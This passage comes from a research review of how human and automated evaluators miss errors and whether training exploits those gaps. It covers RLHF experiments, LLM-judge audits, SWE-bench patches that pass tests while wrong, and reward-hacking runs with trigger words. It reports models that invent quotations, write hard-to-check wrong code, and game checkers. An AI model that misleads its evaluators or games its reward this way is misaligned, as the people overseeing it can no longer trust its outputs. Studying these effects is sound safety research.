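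*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports on 348 taxi rides in Athens in which passengers posed as residents, Greeks who didn't know the city, or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the route, and were more likely to manipulate the bill when passengers seemed not to know the local tariffs. A general willingness to cheat strangers wouldn't explain why the type of cheating depended on what the passenger couldn't check. Tax data can't show this as clearly, because cash and wages mostly go to different people.

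Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers in markets for credence goods*, took computers to repair shops. The average bill was about €70, but it was more than 80% higher when the customer mentioned that insurance would cover it, mainly because shops replaced more parts than necessary and charged for too much working time. In a survey, repair shops mostly attributed such differences to insured customers caring less about the price.

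An insured customer can judge a repair as well as an uninsured one but has less reason to question the bill. Checking was equally difficult for both groups in the experiment, and only the expected effort differed, so the result supports the view that errors concentrate where people put less effort into checking. This is a different claim from (a), which compares miss rates at equal effort. The NeurIPS reviewers who passed invented references are a similar case.

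### How far AI training resembles this

A taxpayer who leaves out $1,000 of cash income that the state would tax at 25% keeps $250. Weak checks make this misreporting possible, and the tax saved makes it attractive. A model in training usually gains nothing from the flaw itself, because a wrong answer that the evaluator approves earns the same reward as a right one. The closest equivalent is the effort that flawed work saves under a time limit or a penalty on length. Without such a saving, the 55% misreporting rate in the bottom tier is a poor predictor of what training will do.

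Taxpayers also know where the checks are weak, because they get copies of the records that third parties send to the tax authority. A plumber can leave a cash payment off her return the first time she receives one because, like the contractor in the multitask model, she understands what the other side can measure. An AI model in ordinary training has to come across a weak check by chance before it can learn to exploit it.

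The tax data bear on (c), the claim that checkability predicts exploits better than reachability does. Understating wages on a return is as easy as understating cash income, so reachability hardly differs between the tiers, yet misreporting differs enormously. Checkability can therefore predict misbehaviour very well when people understand the evaluator and could easily cheat anywhere. But because reachability hardly varies in these data, they can't establish which of the two predicts better.

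Fear of penalties is another difference, since the Danish threats changed people's returns before the authority had audited any of them. A model that knows nothing about audits can't respond in advance, so audits influence it only through the attempts someone checks. If a deep audit catches one in a hundred flawed outputs, training penalises that one and rewards the other 99, so the penalty has to be very large to outweigh the rewards.

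None of this affects the evidence for (a). How often an examiner misses unreported income depends on her records, skill and time, and it makes little difference whether the taxpayer left it out deliberately or forgot it. There is no reason to expect these limits not to apply to people who check AI output. The studies support (b) much less. Taxpayers and taxi drivers considered the checker when choosing what to do, but (b) also covers systems that change only because training keeps whatever scored well, and none of these studies compared behavior before and after such a process.

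The comparison with people becomes closer as a model learns more about its evaluator, because the model can then predict, as the plumber can, which errors are unlikely to be caught. The same knowledge might also allow an announced audit to deter the model, as audit threats deterred taxpayers in Denmark, but only if the model predicts that the audit will happen and will catch the error.

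## Experiments with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues ran the main human experiment on claim (b), in which people checked a language model's answers and programs. It includes the before-and-after comparison that the studies of taxpayers and taxi drivers lack, though critics have since found serious problems in half of the experiment.

### Approval before and after training

The researchers trained two small models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 to answer questions about long passages and DeepSeek-Coder to write programs. They ran the question-answering training twice, with different reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments for an answer, which earlier researchers had collected without limiting people's time. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies to their own prompts. For programming, the reward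 was the rule described earlier, which gave full marks to programs that passed the two easiest tests.

The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge the answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students judged the programs. The evaluators were fairly careful, because the researchers had started with 45 people for the answers and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who blindly agreed with the model, cheated or were very careless in a trial round. Evaluators also earned more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 on a question, and up to $9 on a program). They stated how confident they were that an output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

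Training barely improved correctness in any of the three settings, but people approved the outputs more often.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong approvals, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
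| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times, about 100 in each setting, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question settings and for nine of the ten who judged programs, so a few gullible people don't explain it either. But ten people is a small sample, and the programming result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

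Roughly half of the answers were correct, so an error rate above 50% means that people approved wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened after training on imitated verdicts, when Youden's index, the approval rate for right answers minus that for wrong ones, fell from about 0.14 to about −0.17. The equation of Rad and colleagues predicts that wrong answers would have displaced right ones if developers had then used these people's verdicts as the reward.

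The programming numbers support the stronger form of (b), in which errors that evaluators miss become more common relative to sound work. If 35% of the programs were correct both before and after training, wrongly approved programs rose from 19% to 31% of all programs. Filtering alone wouldn't cause this increase, because it adds no errors.

Correctness didn't rise, which is a little puzzling. A correct program always passes both easy tests, so the reward favoured correct programs over wrong ones on average. Perhaps the model couldn't solve many of the problems at all. On those problems, only wrong programs that happened to handle simple inputs could earn a reward.

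### How the wrong outputs changed

Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one pair, the student approved the trained model's program, which passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, and rejected the untrained model's, which passed 58.3%.

The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that a reader can check one at a time) and more branching paths. The students often began by looking for lines that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the end of a list. The trained model wrote fewer such lines. With hard-to-follow code and no obvious mistake to find, the students relied on their own simple tests.

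In the question-answering task, the untrained model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, for example supporting option A for several sentences and then switching to B, while the trained model's arguments supported one option throughout. Both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. In a question about open-access publishing, it produced apparent quotations from the passage containing economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, and its causal fallacies were less obvious.

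The evaluators tried at least as hard after training as before. On questions, they used the full three minutes both times. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The comparison is therefore close to the equal-effort one that (a) and (b) require.

It doesn't quite establish that the errors became more time-consuming to check, though, because nobody timed a careful checker on the two sets of outputs. This seems likely for programs, since finding the flaw took either harder tests or a close reading of tangled code. For answers, exposing a misleading selection of real fragments requires reading the text around them, but searching a passage for an invented quotation takes seconds. So in some of the extra wrong approvals, people probably skipped a quick check, as with the fabricated references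 at NeurIPS.

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, and wrong approvals increased far less than under the proxy rewards. On programs, the evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. On questions, they often chose "unsure" because this reward did not improve the explanations. Flaws in the proxy rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seem to have caused most of the rise in wrong approvals.

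### Information missing from the reward

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found in the code that neither reward model for the questions received the passage. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so neither had the information needed to judge whether the answer was right.

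The model in training also lacked much of the information it needed. The code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. When the critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough to answer the question. In the critics' own runs of the original code, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. A model that can't find the right answer, and wouldn't get more reward for giving it, can only improve its score by sounding plausible.

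Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were part of the design, since people with little time can't check a long article either. That is true of some raters, but in the published paper they present their setup as standard RLHF and don't discuss the missing passage. The critics add that in the earlier research the design drew on, judges without the full text had other help, including a tool that marked whether each quotation was genuine.

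The critics then repaired the Chatbot Arena version. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model with room for longer texts, so that both the reward model and the model in training could see the full passage. They also instructed the model in training to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with about 50% after the original training. When they kept the newer model and instructions but removed the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but now it didn't. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but the change of model or instructions must explain at least part of why accuracy stopped falling.

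The critics did not repeat the human part of the study, so the main question is still open. A model that is right 72% of the time still gets the other questions wrong, and nobody has tested whether people approve those wrong answers more often than they approved wrong answers before training. The critics accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

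For (b), the question-answering results now support a narrower conclusion, because they apply to a reward under which correctness was impossible to check, not just costly. Extrapolating from them to a rater who has the passage but too little time would be a mistake, because even a rushed rater catches some wrong answers, so the reward still favours right ones to some extent.

The programming results are more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code without helper functions and ruled out some correct solutions. But the reward still contained information about correctness, because any program that fails an easy test is wrong. The critics would be surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs. However, the results come from ten students and one small model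 that is far less capable than current systems. The researchers also never varied the time limit, so nobody knows whether the students would have caught the incorrect programs they missed with half an hour to check them.

### Wrong figures in emissions tables

A much larger experiment, which involved no training, bears on (a). In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions and a suggestion, for example that a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020 were 533 tonnes. Workers judged whether the suggestion was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions, so they knew which were wrong and why.

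People missed more errors when checking required more skill. They caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although every screen showed a summary of the rules.

The researchers did not assign error types at random. Everyone saw the same ten tables, of which the researchers scored seven, and only four of those contained an error, so the results for each error type rest on very few tables. If the table with the conceptual error was also badly laid out or ambiguous, that would have lowered the catch rate too. Beck and colleagues suspect that two tables with very low accuracy were difficult or ambiguous. On one of these, the suggestion was correct, but only 21% of people accepted it,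 because recognizing it as correct required knowing about two different ways to account for purchased electricity. In this experiment, missing knowledge therefore led people both to accept wrong suggestions and to reject correct ones, so a theory that covers only wrong approvals would be incomplete.

If people spend equally long on each table and are as likely to find an error in one second as in the next, miss rates of 18% and 69% imply that conceptual errors take about 4.6 times as long to find. But people who don't understand the accounting rules may never find the error, however long they look. More time would reduce misses under the first explanation but not the second, and the experiment didn't vary the time.

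The study randomly varied three other things, including whether workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The half who had to do this rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), although this difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics. This is good evidence that effort affects verdicts, but the effort here comes after the check. A rater who suspects an error may approve it anyway because a rejection means more work. Developers who require written reasons only for rejections could create the same problem, even on outputs that take no effort to check.

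The researchers also promised half of the workers a chance at a £0.75 bonus, to be paid to the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was too small or seemed out of reach, or because the workers were already doing their best. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a somewhat similar result. People with more at stake thought for longer but, if anything, tended to defer more often to an AI that was wrong. More motivation didn't improve checking in either study, as one would expect if people lack knowledge rather than effort.

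People's later verdicts did not depend on whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, but they did depend on attitudes to AI. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors than people who liked it, even though both groups saw the same tables. The miss rate a developer measured would therefore differ depending on whether it used enthusiastic or sceptical staff.

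### Fifty-minute code reviews

Time limits can't be the whole explanation for missed bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. Some inserted subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, and others reviewed the altered programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, and could run the code, look things up and decline a task. Most of the programs were short, and reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, whereas Wen and colleagues set a ten-minute limit.

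Even so, the contractors caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than either ordinary ChatGPT or a model trained to criticize code.

McAleese and colleagues read through the human reviews and give three reasons why reviewers missed bugs, ranked by their impression of importance, not by measurement. First, the contractors made fewer comments when they worked without a model's help. Second, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, for example of a particular Python library. Third, some of the bugs were hard to spot. The first reason is about effort, because a reviewer who stops after two comments has put in less effort, even if 50 minutes have passed. Only the other two are clearly about how hard the code is to check. If the ranking is right, low effort matters more than either of the others alone, though the two together could still matter more.

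The inserted bugs were also unusual, because the contractors tested each one against a model critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts. This made the bugs harder for everyone, including the research team. McAleese and colleagues also used a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a rater had already noticed. These were easier for people, partly because a bug that no rater noticed could not enter the set. Comparing catch rates between the two sets would therefore exaggerate the effect of subtlety.

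One result suggests that people approve flawed work partly because flaws are hard to find. The researchers took answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, and had a model look for problems. When the model reported one, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without any criticism, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time. Confirming a flaw takes less effort than finding it, so model critics might help. The two figures come from different sets of answers, though, because the 24% covers only those in which the model had reported a problem. Reading a criticism can also lead a contractor to believe in a problem that doesn't exist.

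### Length, time pressure and subtlety

The original claim names long outputs, hurried raters and subtle flaws together. Experiments have separated them to different degrees.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had a model choose an answer and then write explanations of it in three lengths and with three degrees of expressed confidence. About 180 people judged how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length came with no gain in accuracy. Because the answer stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of length on trust.

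However, the effect of explanation length may not come from the difficulty of checking. Many of the questions required specialist knowledge that most participants probably lacked, so they couldn't have checked a short explanation either. They seem to have taken length as a sign of quality. Confident wording can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite research by Hosking and colleagues (2023) in which people approved flawed answers that sounded assertive, and a case in which a model trained on a reward learned from users' upvotes produced longer but worse answers. Length and assertiveness are easy to see, so a system can exploit these preferences without producing anything that is hard to check.

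Persuasive writing may do more harm when the AI is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with explanations, and much of the increase came from wrong predictions. People spent much longer on the most persuasive explanations, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Wen and colleagues saw something similar with programs, where people spent slightly more time and still made more mistakes.

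Errors aren't always harder to catch in longer outputs. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge a model's answers to 15 reasoning problems. Seven of the answers had a wrong conclusion after otherwise sound reasoning. People caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. But the longest answer had only 150 words. Each problem was also shown with an answer of only one length, so each percentage depends on two or three problems that may have differed in difficulty. The confidence intervals are wide too, such as 36% to 71% for medium answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) finds that the effect of length on the accuracy of language model judges also varies between datasets.

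Most of the evidence on time pressure comes from tasks similar to rating AI outputs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong estimate. These switches were no more common under the time limit, but the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight and made larger mistakes. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less. If the result carries over to rating AI outputs, time pressure might affect the severity of missed errors more than their number.

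Extra time may also help people less when they begin with an AI's view. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to make a decision based on conflicting documents and defend it in an essay. The longer time substantially improved the essays of those who began without a language model, but hardly helped those who had one from the start. The participants were not grading the model's output, so the study only suggests that a rater who reads a fluent wrong answer first may gain little from extra time.

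Studies that only record how long people take are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy overall (r = 0.099), and among people who saw only a model's explanation, those who took longer were less accurate. Beck and colleagues also found almost no simple correlation, but once they controlled for other factors, slower workers let fewer errors through. People spend longer on harder items, which can hide the benefit of extra time. They also respond to cues unrelated to difficulty. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners, who looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, by up to 60% for complex code, although people had written all of it. The researchers did not measure whether the practitioners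 found more faults when they looked longer.

Subtlety matters most for (a), and none of these experiments isolates it. Beck and colleagues come closest, but their error types are tied to particular tables. A better experiment would insert either a simple or a subtle bug into one correct program, then randomly assign reviewers a bug and a time limit. Separate experts would time how long each bug takes to find. If reviewers are as likely to find a bug in one minute as in the next, doubling their time should square the miss rate, reducing 69% to 48% and 18% to 3%. If the 69% hardly moved, the reviewers would lack the knowledge to find the bug, and paying them for more time would help little.

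## Error patterns in automated judges and tests

Error rates are easier to measure for an automated evaluator than for a person, because researchers can run the evaluator on thousands of outputs whose correctness they already know. They usually do this with a fixed set of outputs, before any system has trained against the evaluator. Language-model judges partly fit claim (a), that evaluators miss more flaws where checking takes more effort, but simple answer checkers mostly don't.

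### Hard problems and well-hidden mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions. A judge was given the problem and a solution but no answer key, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

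Gupta and Joshi found that wrong rejections rose steadily with difficulty, from 0.6% of correct solutions in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest. Wrong approvals showed no clear trend with difficulty.

This is probably because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. A judge is more likely to get a hard problem wrong, and it then rejects correct solutions because they disagree with its answer. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution. A judge with a wrong answer still rejects most wrong solutions, because there are many possible wrong answers and two of them usually differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model's most common answer was right only 37% of the time, but grading attempts by whether they matched that answer gave the correct verdict 92% of the time.

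Judges more often approved wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B missed 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it.

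The difficulty of a task is separate from the difficulty of checking an output. Two wrong solutions to the same problem can take very different amounts of work to find the flaw in. A reader can notice a contradiction without solving anything, but finding an overlooked case means working through the problem.

The trend may have causes other than the effort of checking, since nobody measured how much reasoning a judge needs to find each type of mistake. Models may share mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so the judge may have overlooked the same case when it solved the problem. But the trend held for nearly all the judges, including those from other developers. Faulty answer keys could also contribute. If the key is wrong, a correct solution that the judge approves counts as a missed error. This probably affects strong models more, because fewer of their solutions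 marked wrong are really wrong.

The pattern resembles claim (b) because the remaining errors get harder to catch as models improve. On one set of mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o shrank the gap between a smaller and a larger Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. But these comparisons are between different models, none of which had trained against the judges.

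Hard tasks can be dangerous even if the judges' miss rate on them is ordinary, because judges may also reject many correct solutions. On the hard reasoning problems in everyday language, the judges' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions they accept and the share of wrong ones they reject) was below 50%. Youden's index is then negative, so training on these verdicts would favour wrong answers.

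### Long answers

Most tests of language-model judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* uses outputs that average about 9,250 tokens, including research reports, surveys of scientific literature, stories and medical reviews. In 1,944 tasks, judges try to reproduce expert verdicts. The researchers tested eight judges, with and without scoring guides and reference material. On average the judges matched the experts 56.4% of the time, and the best combination of judge and supporting material reached 67.4%. Guessing between two outputs would give about 50%.

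Length explains little of the difference between tasks. Without any help, Qwen3-Max matched the experts on 71–72% of comparisons between scientific surveys, which averaged nearly 29,000 tokens, but on only 54% of those between medical reviews, which averaged fewer than 5,000. Within a task, accuracy generally fell with length in only three of the six datasets. These figures combine both directions of error, so they don't give a miss rate.

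Two failures suggest what goes wrong. In one, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The answer ran to about 12,000 tokens and gave plenty of background on simulation software, but only a few sentences on the orientation problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. A person might need over half an hour to read the answer, but the judge had processed all of it, and checking whether an answer addresses the question doesn't take specialist knowledge. The judge seems to have treated good structure and broad coverage as signs of quality, much as people in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations.

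In the other case, the user asked about a technology called Streamable HTTP, and the answer mainly described a different kind of streaming. Qwen3-Max treated the two as the same and gave the answer 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. This mistake fits (a) better because it came from missing knowledge. The researchers picked both cases as illustrations and don't report how common each type is.

A judge can also approve more errors in long answers simply because they contain more errors, even if its miss rate stays the same. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 small models five related factual questions in one prompt. Accuracy fell from 51.3% on the first question to 30.1% on the fifth. A judge that missed half of all wrong facts, wherever they appeared, would approve about 24 wrong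 facts per 100 first answers and 35 per 100 fifth answers.

### Programs judged by reading

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five language models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. Without running the programs, the models judged whether each one met its description. They wrongly rejected programs much more often than they wrongly approved them. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of correct programs and approved 3.7% of buggy ones.

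When GPT-4o also had to explain its verdict, it rejected 74.1% of the correct programs and approved none of the buggy ones. Youden's index fell from 0.60 to 0.26, although the programs were the same and no harder to check. Most of the other models also tended to reject more correct programs when instructed to do more.

A low miss rate can therefore be misleading. With the same request for an explanation, Llama-3.1-8B approved only 0.4% of buggy programs on MBPP, but it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 91.9% of correct programs. Comparing miss rates between kinds of bug is informative only if the reviewer rejects the correct programs in each group at about the same rate.

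Wrong approval rates were often highest on QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects. Mistral-Small-3.1 approved 40% of the buggy programs there, compared with 5–7% on the other two benchmarks. These bugs may take more work to find, but Jin and Chen don't break down wrong approvals by type of bug. When models correctly rejected a program, they named the right fault in 81% of cases where the program lacked a necessary step, but in only about half of cases where it used a wrong operator. In some of the other cases, the model may have rejected the program without finding the bug.

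*An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026) does compare types of bug. Two small models detected about 60% of bugs in checks for missing values, but only 22% and 17% of complex bugs, such as those involving several interacting components. This gap may not support (a), because the models saw one function at a time and the cause of a complex bug may lie in another. Checking was therefore sometimes impossible rather than costly, as with the missing passages in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. The models did even worse on bugs in converting one type of data to another, which often involve only a line or two.

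*RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests model reviewers on code that describes computer hardware, also finds that they rarely miss bugs but routinely reject correct designs. It reports that artificial bugs hid some of the reviewers' misses, so it recommends using real defects. Many of the bugs in Jin and Chen's study are artificial, so the low rates of wrong approval they found may be underestimates. The largest improvement in *RTLReviewBench* came from asking reviewers for their reasoning before their verdict. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict first, which may be why explanations didn't help in their study.

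### What tests let through

Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80 times as many tests. Measured success rates fell by up to 28.9% because some programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for wrong patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixes to real Python projects. Gupta and Joshi report from this audit that 28.5% of sampled tasks accepted a known-incorrect patch. Rajan has since compared each passing patch with the correct fix and lowered the figure to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks. On three other tasks, the only patches that passed were the correct fix.

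The 22.4% came from Claude Sonnet 4, which Rajan had instructed to write wrong patches that would pass. With the same instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% of the tasks. The tests had not changed, so the percentage depends on the model writing the patches as well as the tests.

Wrong fixes get through these gaps less often in ordinary work. Rajan also examined test-passing patches that an earlier project had collected to train a coding agent. Of 873 patches that differed from the correct fix, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case mentioned in the task description. A model reviewer judged most of these differences harmless and labeled 6.9% of the 873 patches as wrong. A second model's stricter reading would raise this to 10.5%, and no person checked the labels.

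Many of the wrong fixes took little effort to expose. One patch made an exception for the exact case in the test, which a person reading the code could notice quickly. Another loaded only 400 of 589 components, which a program could find by counting them. Using a model to compare the 873 patches with the correct fixes cost $45.88, about five cents per patch. For 55 of the 60 wrong fixes, a model then wrote a test that the correct fix passes and the wrong one fails.

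However, this was easy partly because Rajan had both the wrong patch and the correct fix. People who write a test suite have to imagine what might go wrong. Models aren't reliable at writing tests either. On SWE-bench Verified, 61.9% of the tests they wrote to block wrong patches failed on the correct fix. Most of the effort in covering a gap in a test suite goes into thinking of the right input and stating the right result, while running one more test usually takes very little effort.

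Tests can also reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that did this. These tasks may look hard partly because of their faulty tests, since few models pass a test that rejects correct solutions. The audit therefore doesn't establish that hard tasks are harder to test.

### Spaces, full stops and rounding

The strongest counterevidence to (a) comes from programs that compare a final answer with an answer key. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one checker's failures. Two settings of the same software disagreed on half of the answers.

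Developers write the matching rules by hand and can't easily anticipate every form of a correct answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of correct answers in mathematics on average, but only 35–58% on general science questions. According to the same survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses in the *TinyV* data (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) were correct.

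These are wrong rejections, so they don't contradict a claim about miss rates. But Xin also found wrong approvals where checking takes almost no effort. One checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is just enough to accept 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Among 1,287 answers that were off by one, it accepted every one where the correct answer was 10,000 or more and rejected every one it could judge where the correct answer was lower. Comparing two whole numbers takes a computer almost no effort in either range, so the wrong approvals came from the error allowance rather than the difficulty of checking.

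Language-model judges that approve nearly empty answers also fail where checking costs almost nothing.

Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for other evaluators. The first two rows below come from the same benchmark of 500 mathematics problems.

| Evaluator | Correct work rejected | Wrong work approved |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language-model judge, mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% |
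| Reward model, artificially altered answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak judge with a medical scoring guide | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak judge with a science scoring guide | 4.4% | 19.8% |

On the mathematics benchmark, the rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers, while the language model accepted a third of them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of an evaluator's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. This is also true of test suites. Those that come with a benchmark mostly err by accepting wrong programs, while tests written by models often reject correct ones.

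### Cost or construction

Making the same outputs easier to check reduces errors. In one part of the long-form benchmark, where judges decide whether a long piece of reasoning reaches the right answer, they were right 54.9% of the time on average without the correct answer and 81.7% with it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models the correct answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The models judged another model's answers with 96.5% accuracy. This figure may be slightly overstated, because for most questions the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth. Still, the error rate was low on questions that were very hard to answer but whose answers were easy to check.

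More computation doesn't necessarily have the same effect. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that reducing the judges' reasoning effort didn't lower their accuracy, though comparing an answer with a key takes little reasoning. On long outputs, where there was more room to improve, Qwen3-32B did worse with its reasoning mode on (52.5%, against 57.6% with it off). Zhou and colleagues, however, report some benefit from longer reasoning. The judges' errors may come more often from missing knowledge than from too little reasoning, as with the workers who checked emissions figures without understanding the accounting rules.

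Other errors vary with the evaluator even when the outputs and the work of checking them stay the same. When researchers swapped the order of two stories, GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times in 78.7% of pairs, but Kimi-K2.6 did so in 10.6%. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, detailed instructions reduced the share of mistakes that were wrong approvals by 28.9 percentage points. Switching models changed that share by up to 56.1 points, although a typical judge made only about 21 mistakes.

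Wrong approvals fit (a) best when the reasoning is consistent but mistaken, and probably also when a long answer contains specialist errors. Order effects, general leniency, and mistakes over notation and rounding instead come from how the evaluator was built or instructed. Test suites are a mixed case, because a missing test may cost only cents to run but take considerable thought to devise.

This division may shift over time. A developer can correct a bad rounding rule in minutes, but no quick fix will make a judge detect the cases it misses. If developers keep fixing the easy mistakes they find, the remaining errors will increasingly be the difficult ones, and (a) will describe well-maintained evaluators better than neglected ones.

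## Training experiments with known flaws in the reward

An audit of fixed outputs can measure what an evaluator misses, but not whether a system would learn to exploit its mistakes. To test this, researchers give an evaluator a known flaw, train a system on its verdicts, and score the system's outputs with a more accurate checker that doesn't affect the training. So far the results favour reachability as a predictor of exploits, but none of the experiments fairly tested verification cost as an alternative.

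### Trigger words in arithmetic problems

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the true accuracy. Each of the 500 training steps used 64 new problems, with four attempts at each.

They then made the checker approve certain wrong answers. In some runs it approved any answer within 10% of the right one, and in others it approved any output that contained a particular word. Correct answers still earned the full reward. For comparison, other runs had random errors or wrong rejections instead.

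| Flaw in the checker | Final accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Final accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

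The random errors and wrong rejections mostly delayed learning. Accuracy rose and then plateaued with near misses and "Certainly", because almost every attempt soon earned the reward, leaving almost no differences in reward to learn from. Accuracy collapsed with "python".

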